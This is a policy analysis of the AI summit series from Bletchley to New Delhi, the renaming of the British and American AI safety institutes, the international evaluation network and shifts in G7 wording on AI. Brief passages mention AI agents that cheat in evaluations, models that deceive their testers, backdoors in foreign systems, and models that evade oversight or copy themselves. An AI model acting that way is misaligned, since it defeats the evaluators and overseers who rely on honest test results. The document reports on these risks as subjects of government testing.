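Downing Street denied that Britain was using security as a respectable reason for staying close to Washington. "This is not about the U.S.," said its spokesman, Wells, in the Newsday report. He would have said so whether or not it was true, but other evidence shows that ministers were clearly concerned about security. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, held that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs" (quoted by RUSI). Within days of the summit, Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

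At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, leaders adopted a text with hardly more on frontier risks than the Paris statement. But ministers at Seoul also issued a statement that covered those risks more fully, and the Paris summit produced no such companion text.

### The case for a wider agenda, and its critics

French organisers said they had involved more than 700 people and bodies in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. They concluded in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. France wanted to "demystify" AI, with a "shift from science fiction to reality", and promised to showcase 50 projects that served public goals. Modi similarly called on the summit to democratise the technology and make it available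 to everyone, especially in the developing world.

This was a reasonable response to a weakness of Bletchley, its short guest list. Most governments will never oversee a company that trains frontier models. Their more immediate questions are whether their hospitals and schools will get useful AI, and on whose terms, so they have little reason to attend a summit devoted to the dangers of products made elsewhere.

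France had a commercial motive too. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe.

Safety researchers objected more to France's treatment of the existing work than to the additions. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers put discussion of it in a back room, and that participants presented their work on security threats and company frameworks at sessions they had hastily arranged themselves in hotels around the city. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, recall banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They add that the official programme had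 no slot for following up the companies' Seoul promises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase trade unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley.

Those groups did not get much from Paris either, if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that talk of present harms was also "notably muted". Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, did warn that gains from AI could widen inequality, and Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, called the technology's environmental path unsustainable. But investment got most of the attention that extreme risks had received at Bletchley.

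### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all, then covers seven subjects, each with at least one voluntary instrument.

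| Subject | What India and its partners prepared | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | "take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | "recognize" |
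| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | "take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for resilient and efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" the first, "take note" of the second |

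In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without approving it. The drafters also used the word "voluntary" ten times in a text of about two pages, apparently to reassure governments that were still nervous.

The words "risk", "safety" and "safe" do not appear in the text. The endorsers come closest to naming a danger in the paragraph on secure and trusted AI, where they write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but they do not explain what these aspects are. The remedies they list are the security of AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise that AI makes growing demands on energy and natural resources, and that workers will need new skills.

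The New Delhi Declaration only partly returns to the older vocabulary of trustworthy AI. Its endorsers call for AI to be trustworthy and robust, but they do not mention human rights, fairness, privacy, transparency or accountability, all of which the OECD's 2019 principles cover. The declaration covers everyday dangers in less detail than those principles, and extreme dangers in less detail than the Bletchley Declaration.

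India organised the preparations for the New Delhi summit in seven working groups, and two of their themes have different names in the declaration. "Safe and trusted AI" became "*Secure* and Trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "*Access* for Social Empowerment". The word "inclusive", which is in the title of the Paris statement, does not occur in the New Delhi text. The changes fit what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris, although the texts alone cannot show who asked for them.

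Any bargaining over the declaration was finished by 10 February, nine days before leaders came to New Delhi. A revised draft from that date, included in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text apart from small corrections, and the paragraph on secure and trusted AI is identical in both.

### The signatures of the United States, Britain and China

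India published the New Delhi Declaration late on Saturday 21 February 2026, a day after observers expected it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the delay and counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, including the United States and China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by the following Tuesday, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's official list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD.

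The New Delhi list includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. The list is longer than the Paris one but leaves out seven states that signed in Paris, including South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand.

While India was still collecting endorsements, the American delegation was making its views on global governance clear. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the summit on the Friday that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The technology could not lead to a brighter future, he said, under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented this as a continuation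 of Paris, where Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The official summary, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), contrasts global governance with "real AI sovereignty", which the administration proposed to help allies achieve with American technology. (The administration's opposition to UN bodies on AI follows from the same view.)

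Kratsios objected to rules or institutions above the national level, but he did not oppose all rules. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

The American signature is unsurprising, because the text had moved towards the United States rather than the other way round. The endorsers of the New Delhi text promise to respect national sovereignty, and the text creates no institution and never mentions the United Nations. If the Times was right about the three American conditions for Paris, the New Delhi text fully meets two and nearly meets the third, since it discusses energy efficiency without using the word "environment".

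Britain's signature is harder to explain. Its two complaints about the Paris declaration apply even more to the New Delhi one, which has nothing on how global governance should work and only half a sentence on security. Ministers may have decided that these declarations no longer mattered enough to justify refusing to sign, or they may have found it easier to sign with the Americans than without them. The reasons Britain gave in 2025 may still have been real, but it now seems less likely that it applies them to every text.

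### Did wider participation cost the strong language?

Many accounts of the summits assume that hosts accepted weaker wording to bring in more countries. The four main texts appear at first to support this.

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 at first | 27 | 58 at the close | 90 on the official list |
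| Singles out the most capable models | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe" | not stated | not stated |
| Dangers named | cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, problems of control | chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | damage to information integrity, market concentration, inequality | pressure on energy and natural resources |
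| Risk thresholds | no | proposals to follow | no | no |

Participation and strength move in opposite directions here, but there are only four cases and the details do not fit the theory well. The table leaves out the Seoul leaders' declaration, which had the fewest signatories in the series and contained almost nothing on frontier risks. The much larger group of ministers at Seoul wrote about severe risk in more detail than any summit before or since.

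The Paris signatures also count against the idea that mild wording wins support. The Paris text lost the two Bletchley countries that host most of the leading AI companies, one of them because it found the text too weak. The United States, a founding member of the summit series, reportedly demanded that existential risk be left out, and no evidence has emerged that Botswana or Bhutan asked for anything similar. New Zealand's late signature on the Bletchley Declaration also suggests that a strong text need not deter newcomers.

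Changed priorities in a few governments explain more. France and India wanted a summit about growth and access, and after January 2025 the American government wanted no talk of safety. The weak wording in New Delhi secured the American signature alongside the Chinese and Russian ones. That was a tolerable compromise if a declaration is meant to keep rival powers talking until they have something to agree on, but the text gives governments almost no useful guidance on what to do about dangerous models.

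Nobody has tried the obvious experiment of offering 90 governments a text with Bletchley's sentence on catastrophe in it.

### Had the frontier work moved elsewhere?

Defenders of the later summits can argue, with some justification, that serious work on frontier models no longer needed a leaders' declaration. By early 2025 the national safety institutes had formed a network, then chaired by the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that the British and American institutes, with universities and security think tanks in the two countries, had the strongest technical expertise on the major security problems. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes specialists, secure computers and access to the model, which a leaders' summit cannot supply.

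The reply would be stronger if the hosts had planned the move. In Paris, people who worked on frontier risks had to hire their own hotel rooms, which does not look like an orderly transfer to a better forum. The technical bodies also cannot do everything the Seoul ministers had in mind. An institute can measure what a model can do, but deciding how much risk is too much, and who must then act, is political. When thresholds disappeared from the summit texts, no technical body had the authority to take over that decision.

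Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the testing partnerships to grow among "allied nations". China had its own testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai but was outside the network of institutes, so the summits remained one of the few places where Chinese and American officials heard the same discussion of AI risk. There was less of that discussion in the main sessions at Paris and New Delhi.

### Proposals for separate tracks

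A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to avoid the trade-off. The memo's 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, people from Google DeepMind, and researchers at institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, though not all of them support every recommendation.

They considered three possible agendas. A summit only about the governance of advanced AI would make the fastest progress on risk but might look too negative. Adding the benefits of advanced AI, as Seoul had done, would attract more countries and keep the focus on advanced AI. Adding AI issues of every kind, as France was about to do, would be the most inclusive but could draw the summits into disputes such as the one over social media.

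They proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI, which they defined much as the Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI. It would bring together the leading AI companies and countries that met certain criteria, such as strong national capabilities, legal authority over a leading developer, many experts, or existing regulation. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover AI in the public interest. Any work on a political declaration should go into Track 1. Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises, and a small permanent staff would keep the records.

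If France had adopted this plan, the 58 countries could still have issued their statement on inclusion and sustainability, while a smaller group took up the Seoul ministers' thresholds separately. Britain would have had a forum for its questions about national security.

The proposal concedes that two tracks might divide the field artificially. The distribution of power is a more serious problem. Track 1 members would choose the hosts from among themselves, and their committee could propose which other countries to invite to Track 2. A country without a large AI industry would then discuss the benefits of AI while others made decisions about its dangers, even though a pathogen or cyberattack made with AI could reach that country just as easily. Modi had gone to Paris to argue against such an arrangement. The plan also needs the United States in Track 1, and an administration that did not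 want to talk about safety might not have attended.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it might, as long as the agenda was narrow. Work on the security of the few most advanced models does not require the broad regulation that Vance attacked. He advised against steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals and wanted separate processes instead, because mixing extreme risk with inclusion and growth would give weak results on all three. He suggested that a country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help them reach a common understanding of the risks. Campos and Touzet preferred to try two tracks first and create a new forum if that failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared knowledge about civilian nuclear technology. It drew attention to nuclear safety and, in their account, led to a lasting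 international forum.

India gave safety one of seven working groups and published a single declaration for everyone, instead of adopting the split. The result is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

### The next summit, in Geneva

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced that Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris and New Delhi texts, so its past endorsements are compatible with almost any agenda.

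## Why did some governments replace the word safety with security?

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing body. The United States did the same in June 2025, and the international network of such bodies followed in December. Only Britain replaced it with "security". The United States chose "standards and innovation", and the network chose "measurement, evaluation and science", although commentators tend to describe all three changes as a move from safety to security.

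Britain and the United States both founded their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes test advanced models, often before release, and research their risks, but neither can order a company to withhold a model. They depend on companies for access and on politicians for attention, so a name that both groups like can help them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

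Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When the government launched the institute in 2023, the harms it was to test for included bias and misinformation.

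Ten days later, Kyle gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems (Kyle, 2025). However, supporting remedies for bias differs from testing the leading models for it.

The British government's use of "security" still covers loss of control, and so includes much of what diplomats had called safety. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

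He also said a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which includes Chinese models and models that anyone can download.

Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its new team and new exclusion. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. If he was right, the government was mostly correcting a misleading label. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw a government "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". But *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an OECD analyst's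 entry in the organisation's policy database, describes the new mandate as broader, covering both safety and security. Both views are partly right, since the institute stopped covering some social harms and did more work on crime.

Kyle said the new name matched "public expectations", but his letter gives no evidence of what the public expected. The two subjects he ruled out, bias and speech, are close to the ones JD Vance had complained about in Paris that same week. The change may therefore have been meant for Washington, but Kyle may simply have wanted to keep a small body out of arguments about the political views of chatbots.

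### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety" when it was renamed. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had settled on that name and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities. Two days earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had described the institute's purpose in terms of safety. He wanted someone to answer the question "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, though he added that the government would not regulate.

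By 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited in this way. This is an odd introduction to the centre's mandate, because most of its listed tasks concern national security. The administration dropped "safety" because it associated the word with regulation, but it kept the security work.

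The two mandates of 2025 compare as follows.

| Subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | yes | yes |
| Fraud, child abuse images | yes, with a new team | not named |
| Risks from the models themselves | yes | not named, except hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Bias and freedom of speech | ruled out | not named |
| Foreign models | models from any country | "adversary" systems, their adoption and the state of competition |
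| Opposing foreign regulation | no | yes |

Before the change, the American body's job was to understand and define the risks inherent in AI systems and to offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its new mandate concentrates on "demonstrable risks". That is a sensible rule for a body with few staff, but it disfavors work on loss of control, because the evidence for that danger was largely indirect in 2025. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with foreign systems, where the worry is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. It does not clearly cover an American model that deceives its testers without anyone having planned it.

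The staff have studied something like this anyway. The centre's research blog, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.)

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, called the change a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's testing tasks support the second reading. But its last listed task is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to ensure American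 dominance of international standards, which supports Carvao's reading. That task makes the centre a less neutral judge of American models, however good its scientists are.

A later renaming shows that an agency's name can change while its mandate stays almost the same. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. The next month CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate on NIST's site is almost word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI".

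The institute's outside consortium of more than 280 organisations also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called this a continued shift away from safety. Yet NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security at the same time. Another of the consortium's six groups has "Bias Effects" in its title but aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

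### The international network

The network began in November 2024, following the Seoul leaders' Statement of Intent. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, are represented only through the EU. Kenya is the only African member, and China has never joined.

Members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change on 8 December, and the British government announced it the next day. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected the group's "evolving priorities", so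 that the science of testing could keep pace with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator.

That doesn't explain what was wrong with "safety". "Measurement" has the advantage that every member can agree to it, including an American administration that had dropped "safety" six months before. American and British officials later described the same work quite differently. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said its purpose was to "make trust the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aims as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

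Most of the other members did not follow. Singapore, Canada, Japan and South Korea still have AI safety institutes by name. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name and two weeks before the network dropped it from its own. France's body, founded two weeks before the British change, is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. At least five of the ten members therefore use "safety" in their institutes' names, and those institutes work on the same problems as the two that dropped the word.

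### What the network tested and agreed

In July 2025, while the network still had its old name, its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, because ministers at Seoul had wanted more data on the risks agents pose. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and it aimed more to learn how to evaluate agents than to rank the ones tested. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because they take a series of actions instead of giving one answer that someone can mark. An agent may reach a harmless result by a dangerous route, or fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

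Seven months after the exercise, members still listed the testing of whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, as an open question in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

That document came out on 13 February 2026 and concerns automated evaluations, in which software runs the questions and scores the answers. Members agreed on eight points:

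1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it as people normally use it.
4. They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
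7. They should include estimates of uncertainty and design tests that resemble real use.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

The third point probably matters most to governments. A model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed after fifty attempts with better instructions and the right software. Testers call getting this best performance out of a model *elicitation*. Unless two institutes agree on how to do it, they could test the same model and honestly report opposite results.

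The other open questions were whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm), what to test first when money and staff are short, how flexible report templates should be, and what evaluators should keep confidential. The members did not discuss how much risk is too much, so this document also leaves out the thresholds that ministers had raised at Seoul. The word "safety" appears in it only as part of the network's former name.

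The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued a first guide to best practice, which the Australian Department of Industry published on 24 July (*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation, and keeping logs of each test. The guide is meant for outside evaluators, whom it describes as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" (NAAIMES, 2026). Preventing catastrophe would be just as good a reason to want outside evaluators, and the guide would be as useful to a government with that aim as to one that wanted more AI in its hospitals.

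Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, considers the network one of the most tangible policy innovations of the summit series (Finlay 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The network has so far produced shared testing methods but has not reached a joint judgment on any model.

### Did the national institutes' work change?

Testing in Britain continued much as before. The institute and its American counterpart had tested models together before release under their old names, and NIST lists another joint exercise under their new ones. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary work with the two bodies in October 2025 to strengthen their models' safeguards.

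When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. It released its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (UK government's *AI Security Institute*), in a sentence that uses neither "safety" nor "security" except in the institute's name.

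The published American work changed more. Before the renaming, the work NIST lists includes draft guidelines and a test with Britain before a model's release. Afterwards, the evaluations it names are mostly of Chinese models that were already public: several from the company DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released that June. Someone who read only the American centre's public assessments would get the impression that dangerous AI comes from China, but the centre was also testing American models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

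Resources explain part of the difference between the two bodies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the American centre, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. The documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

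### The case for security language

The best argument for the new vocabulary is that it allowed government testing of AI models to continue. The Trump administration did not want to talk about safety and could have closed the office its predecessor had founded. It kept the office and its scientists' work on cyberattacks and pathogens, under a name it preferred. Governments wary of regulation can accept checks on whether a model helps people make nerve gas. They are more likely to resist if the same office also seems to be trying to influence which opinions a chatbot may express.

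The other argument is that if staff are scarce, governments should use them for work that nobody else can do. Kyle noted a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. Few people can test for these, and some of the tests require secret knowledge about weapons that universities and companies don't have. Regulators, courts and academics can investigate other serious problems, such as bias in hiring software, without a secure laboratory.

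The division is less clear in practice. The network warns in its eighth point that a model's safeguards may work differently from one language to another. If a model refuses in English to explain how to culture a pathogen but answers in another language, anyone with a translation program can get past the safeguard. A security office might ignore this problem because uneven treatment of languages looks like a question of fairness.

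### What security language can cost

Birtwhistle and Carvao worried that some subjects would lose attention. This has happened to bias in Britain, at least inside the institute. A list of frontier risks can still be broader. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) includes slow effects on employment and education among its five kinds of frontier risk, alongside crime and loss of control.

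Security language can also turn a shared danger into a contest between countries. The American mandate treats models differently depending on which country they come from, but Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere shows that a security mandate doesn't have to do this. In September 2026 the contest extended to an ally, when Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Washington had reversed course by 12 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had already called it "unserious" for Britain to rely on its institute beyond the next two years, because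 Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

The clearest harm so far is secrecy at CAISI, the US centre, which does not have "security" in its name. In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Its assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared on its website, which suggests an exception for Chinese models. In September the administration had not yet released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its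 research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI out of open politics. The word "security" alone doesn't seem to cause this, since Britain's AI Security Institute published on Mythos within a week. Who controls publication matters more, and in Washington security officials took that control from a civilian agency.

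Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help attackers. In a paper for the network, Canada's AI Safety Institute proposed that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method and withhold only the hazardous details, such as test questions on weapons and the techniques that defeated the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that paper. The American centre could probably have published most of its assessments under the Canadian proposal.

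## How has the wording of the G7 and G20 changed?

The guest list changed at every AI summit, which makes the summits' texts hard to compare. G7 and G20 texts can be compared more fairly because largely the same governments write them every year. All seven G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the G20. In 2026, these seven countries endorsed one passage on AI in the G7 and another in the G20 within eleven weeks, and the two have little in common.

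### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, its leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code aims "to promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide", according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). President Biden used the same three adjectives that day in his executive order on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy" AI, as VentureBeat noted.

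The code, which AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) reproduces, lists eleven actions. Developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish what a system can do, where it fails and which uses suit it;
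4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. protect their models against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff;
7. mark AI-made content, for instance with watermarks, so that people can recognise it;
8. give priority to research on risks and safeguards;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
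10. help to develop international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the material they use.

The code's first action lists dangers that developers should watch for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation. The G7 wrote about weapons and self-copying models more than six months before the ministers at Seoul did. Two days after issuing the code, the same seven governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which does not use the word "weapon".

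The code covers safety in its first action, security in its sixth, and privacy, a standard concern of trustworthy AI, in its last. A developer that finds a dangerous ability should reduce the risk, but unlike the commitments companies made at Seoul, the code sets no threshold at which the developer must withhold the model.

The leaders wrote that they wanted to manage risks while "keeping humankind at the center" (G7 (2023)), and they promised to review both documents as the technology changed. The wider Hiroshima framework also came to include principles for "all AI actors", according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents of Achievement*. The term, which comes from the OECD, extends these principles beyond developers.

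The G7 continued the Hiroshima work in 2024, when Italy held the presidency and hosted the leaders in Apulia. The Japanese ministry lists documents from that year and from Canada's presidency in 2025.

### Prosperity at Kananaskis

A year later, at Kananaskis in Alberta, Canada, the G7 leaders replaced their usual long communiqué with a series of short statements on subjects from migrant smuggling to quantum computing, as Pique Newsmagazine (2025) reported.

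In a statement on "AI for Prosperity", dated 17 June 2025, the G7 leaders called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" (G7 (2025)). "Secure" now came first, and "responsible" had replaced "safe". The leaders said this AI should benefit people, promote national security and mitigate "negative externalities", the economists' term for harm to third parties. That term could cover both an engineered pathogen and the noise from a data centre, so it gives officials much less guidance than the list of dangers in the Hiroshima code.

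The practical plans were about using AI in government. Canada would hold "rapid solution labs" on barriers to adopting AI in public services, and members would draw up a road map for successful projects and a catalogue of AI tools to share, according to The Canadian Press' *G7 members agree to increase use of artificial intelligence in public sector* (2025). The G7's industry and digital ministers later reported that they had held the labs and were working on the road map and catalogue (G7 (2025)).

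The leaders also promised to help close digital divides in line with the UN's Global Digital Compact. According to the Times, Washington had refused any mention of the UN in the Paris statement four months earlier. Either that report oversimplified Washington's position, or the Americans cared less about mentioning the UN in a text they otherwise liked.

### What the leaders wrote at Evian

At Evian, in France, the G7 leaders adopted nine statements, and none of the nine is about AI. (They did issue one on a safer digital space for minors.) Their passage on frontier models is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, after paragraphs on oil reserves, trade and the International Monetary Fund. It begins "In light of the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models", and the leaders then make three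 requests:

1. Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, in finance and elsewhere, and consider what it could mean for productivity and jobs. They should coordinate with financial supervisors and with representatives of global financial institutions and technology companies.
2. The G7 cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial system, should "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". The leaders again give "recent developments" in frontier models as the reason.
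3. Cybersecurity agencies should have "further dialogue" with relevant institutions in existing G7 groups. The leaders only "encourage" this.

These tasks are modest, and nobody has to test a model, set a threshold or report back by a given date. The leaders asked officials to discuss how frontier models could affect financial stability, though iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that officials would be "assessing" this. The passage uses neither "safe" nor "trustworthy", and the statement's only use of "safe" concerns shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

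Egypt, Kenya and South Korea support the statement as partner countries. South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit and Kenya had signed at Bletchley, while Egypt had not joined the texts from either summit. Their support shows that the language about frontier models did not deter them, but it is weak evidence of their views on AI because the statement is long and mostly about energy and trade imbalances. India and Brazil also took part in the summit as partners, but the statement does not list them as supporters.

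| | Hiroshima code (2023) | Kananaskis statement (2025) | Evian passage (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | "advanced AI systems" | AI in general | "frontier artificial intelligence models" |
| Kind of AI wanted | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | not stated |
| Who should act | developers | governments, above all in public services | finance ministries, central banks, cyber experts |
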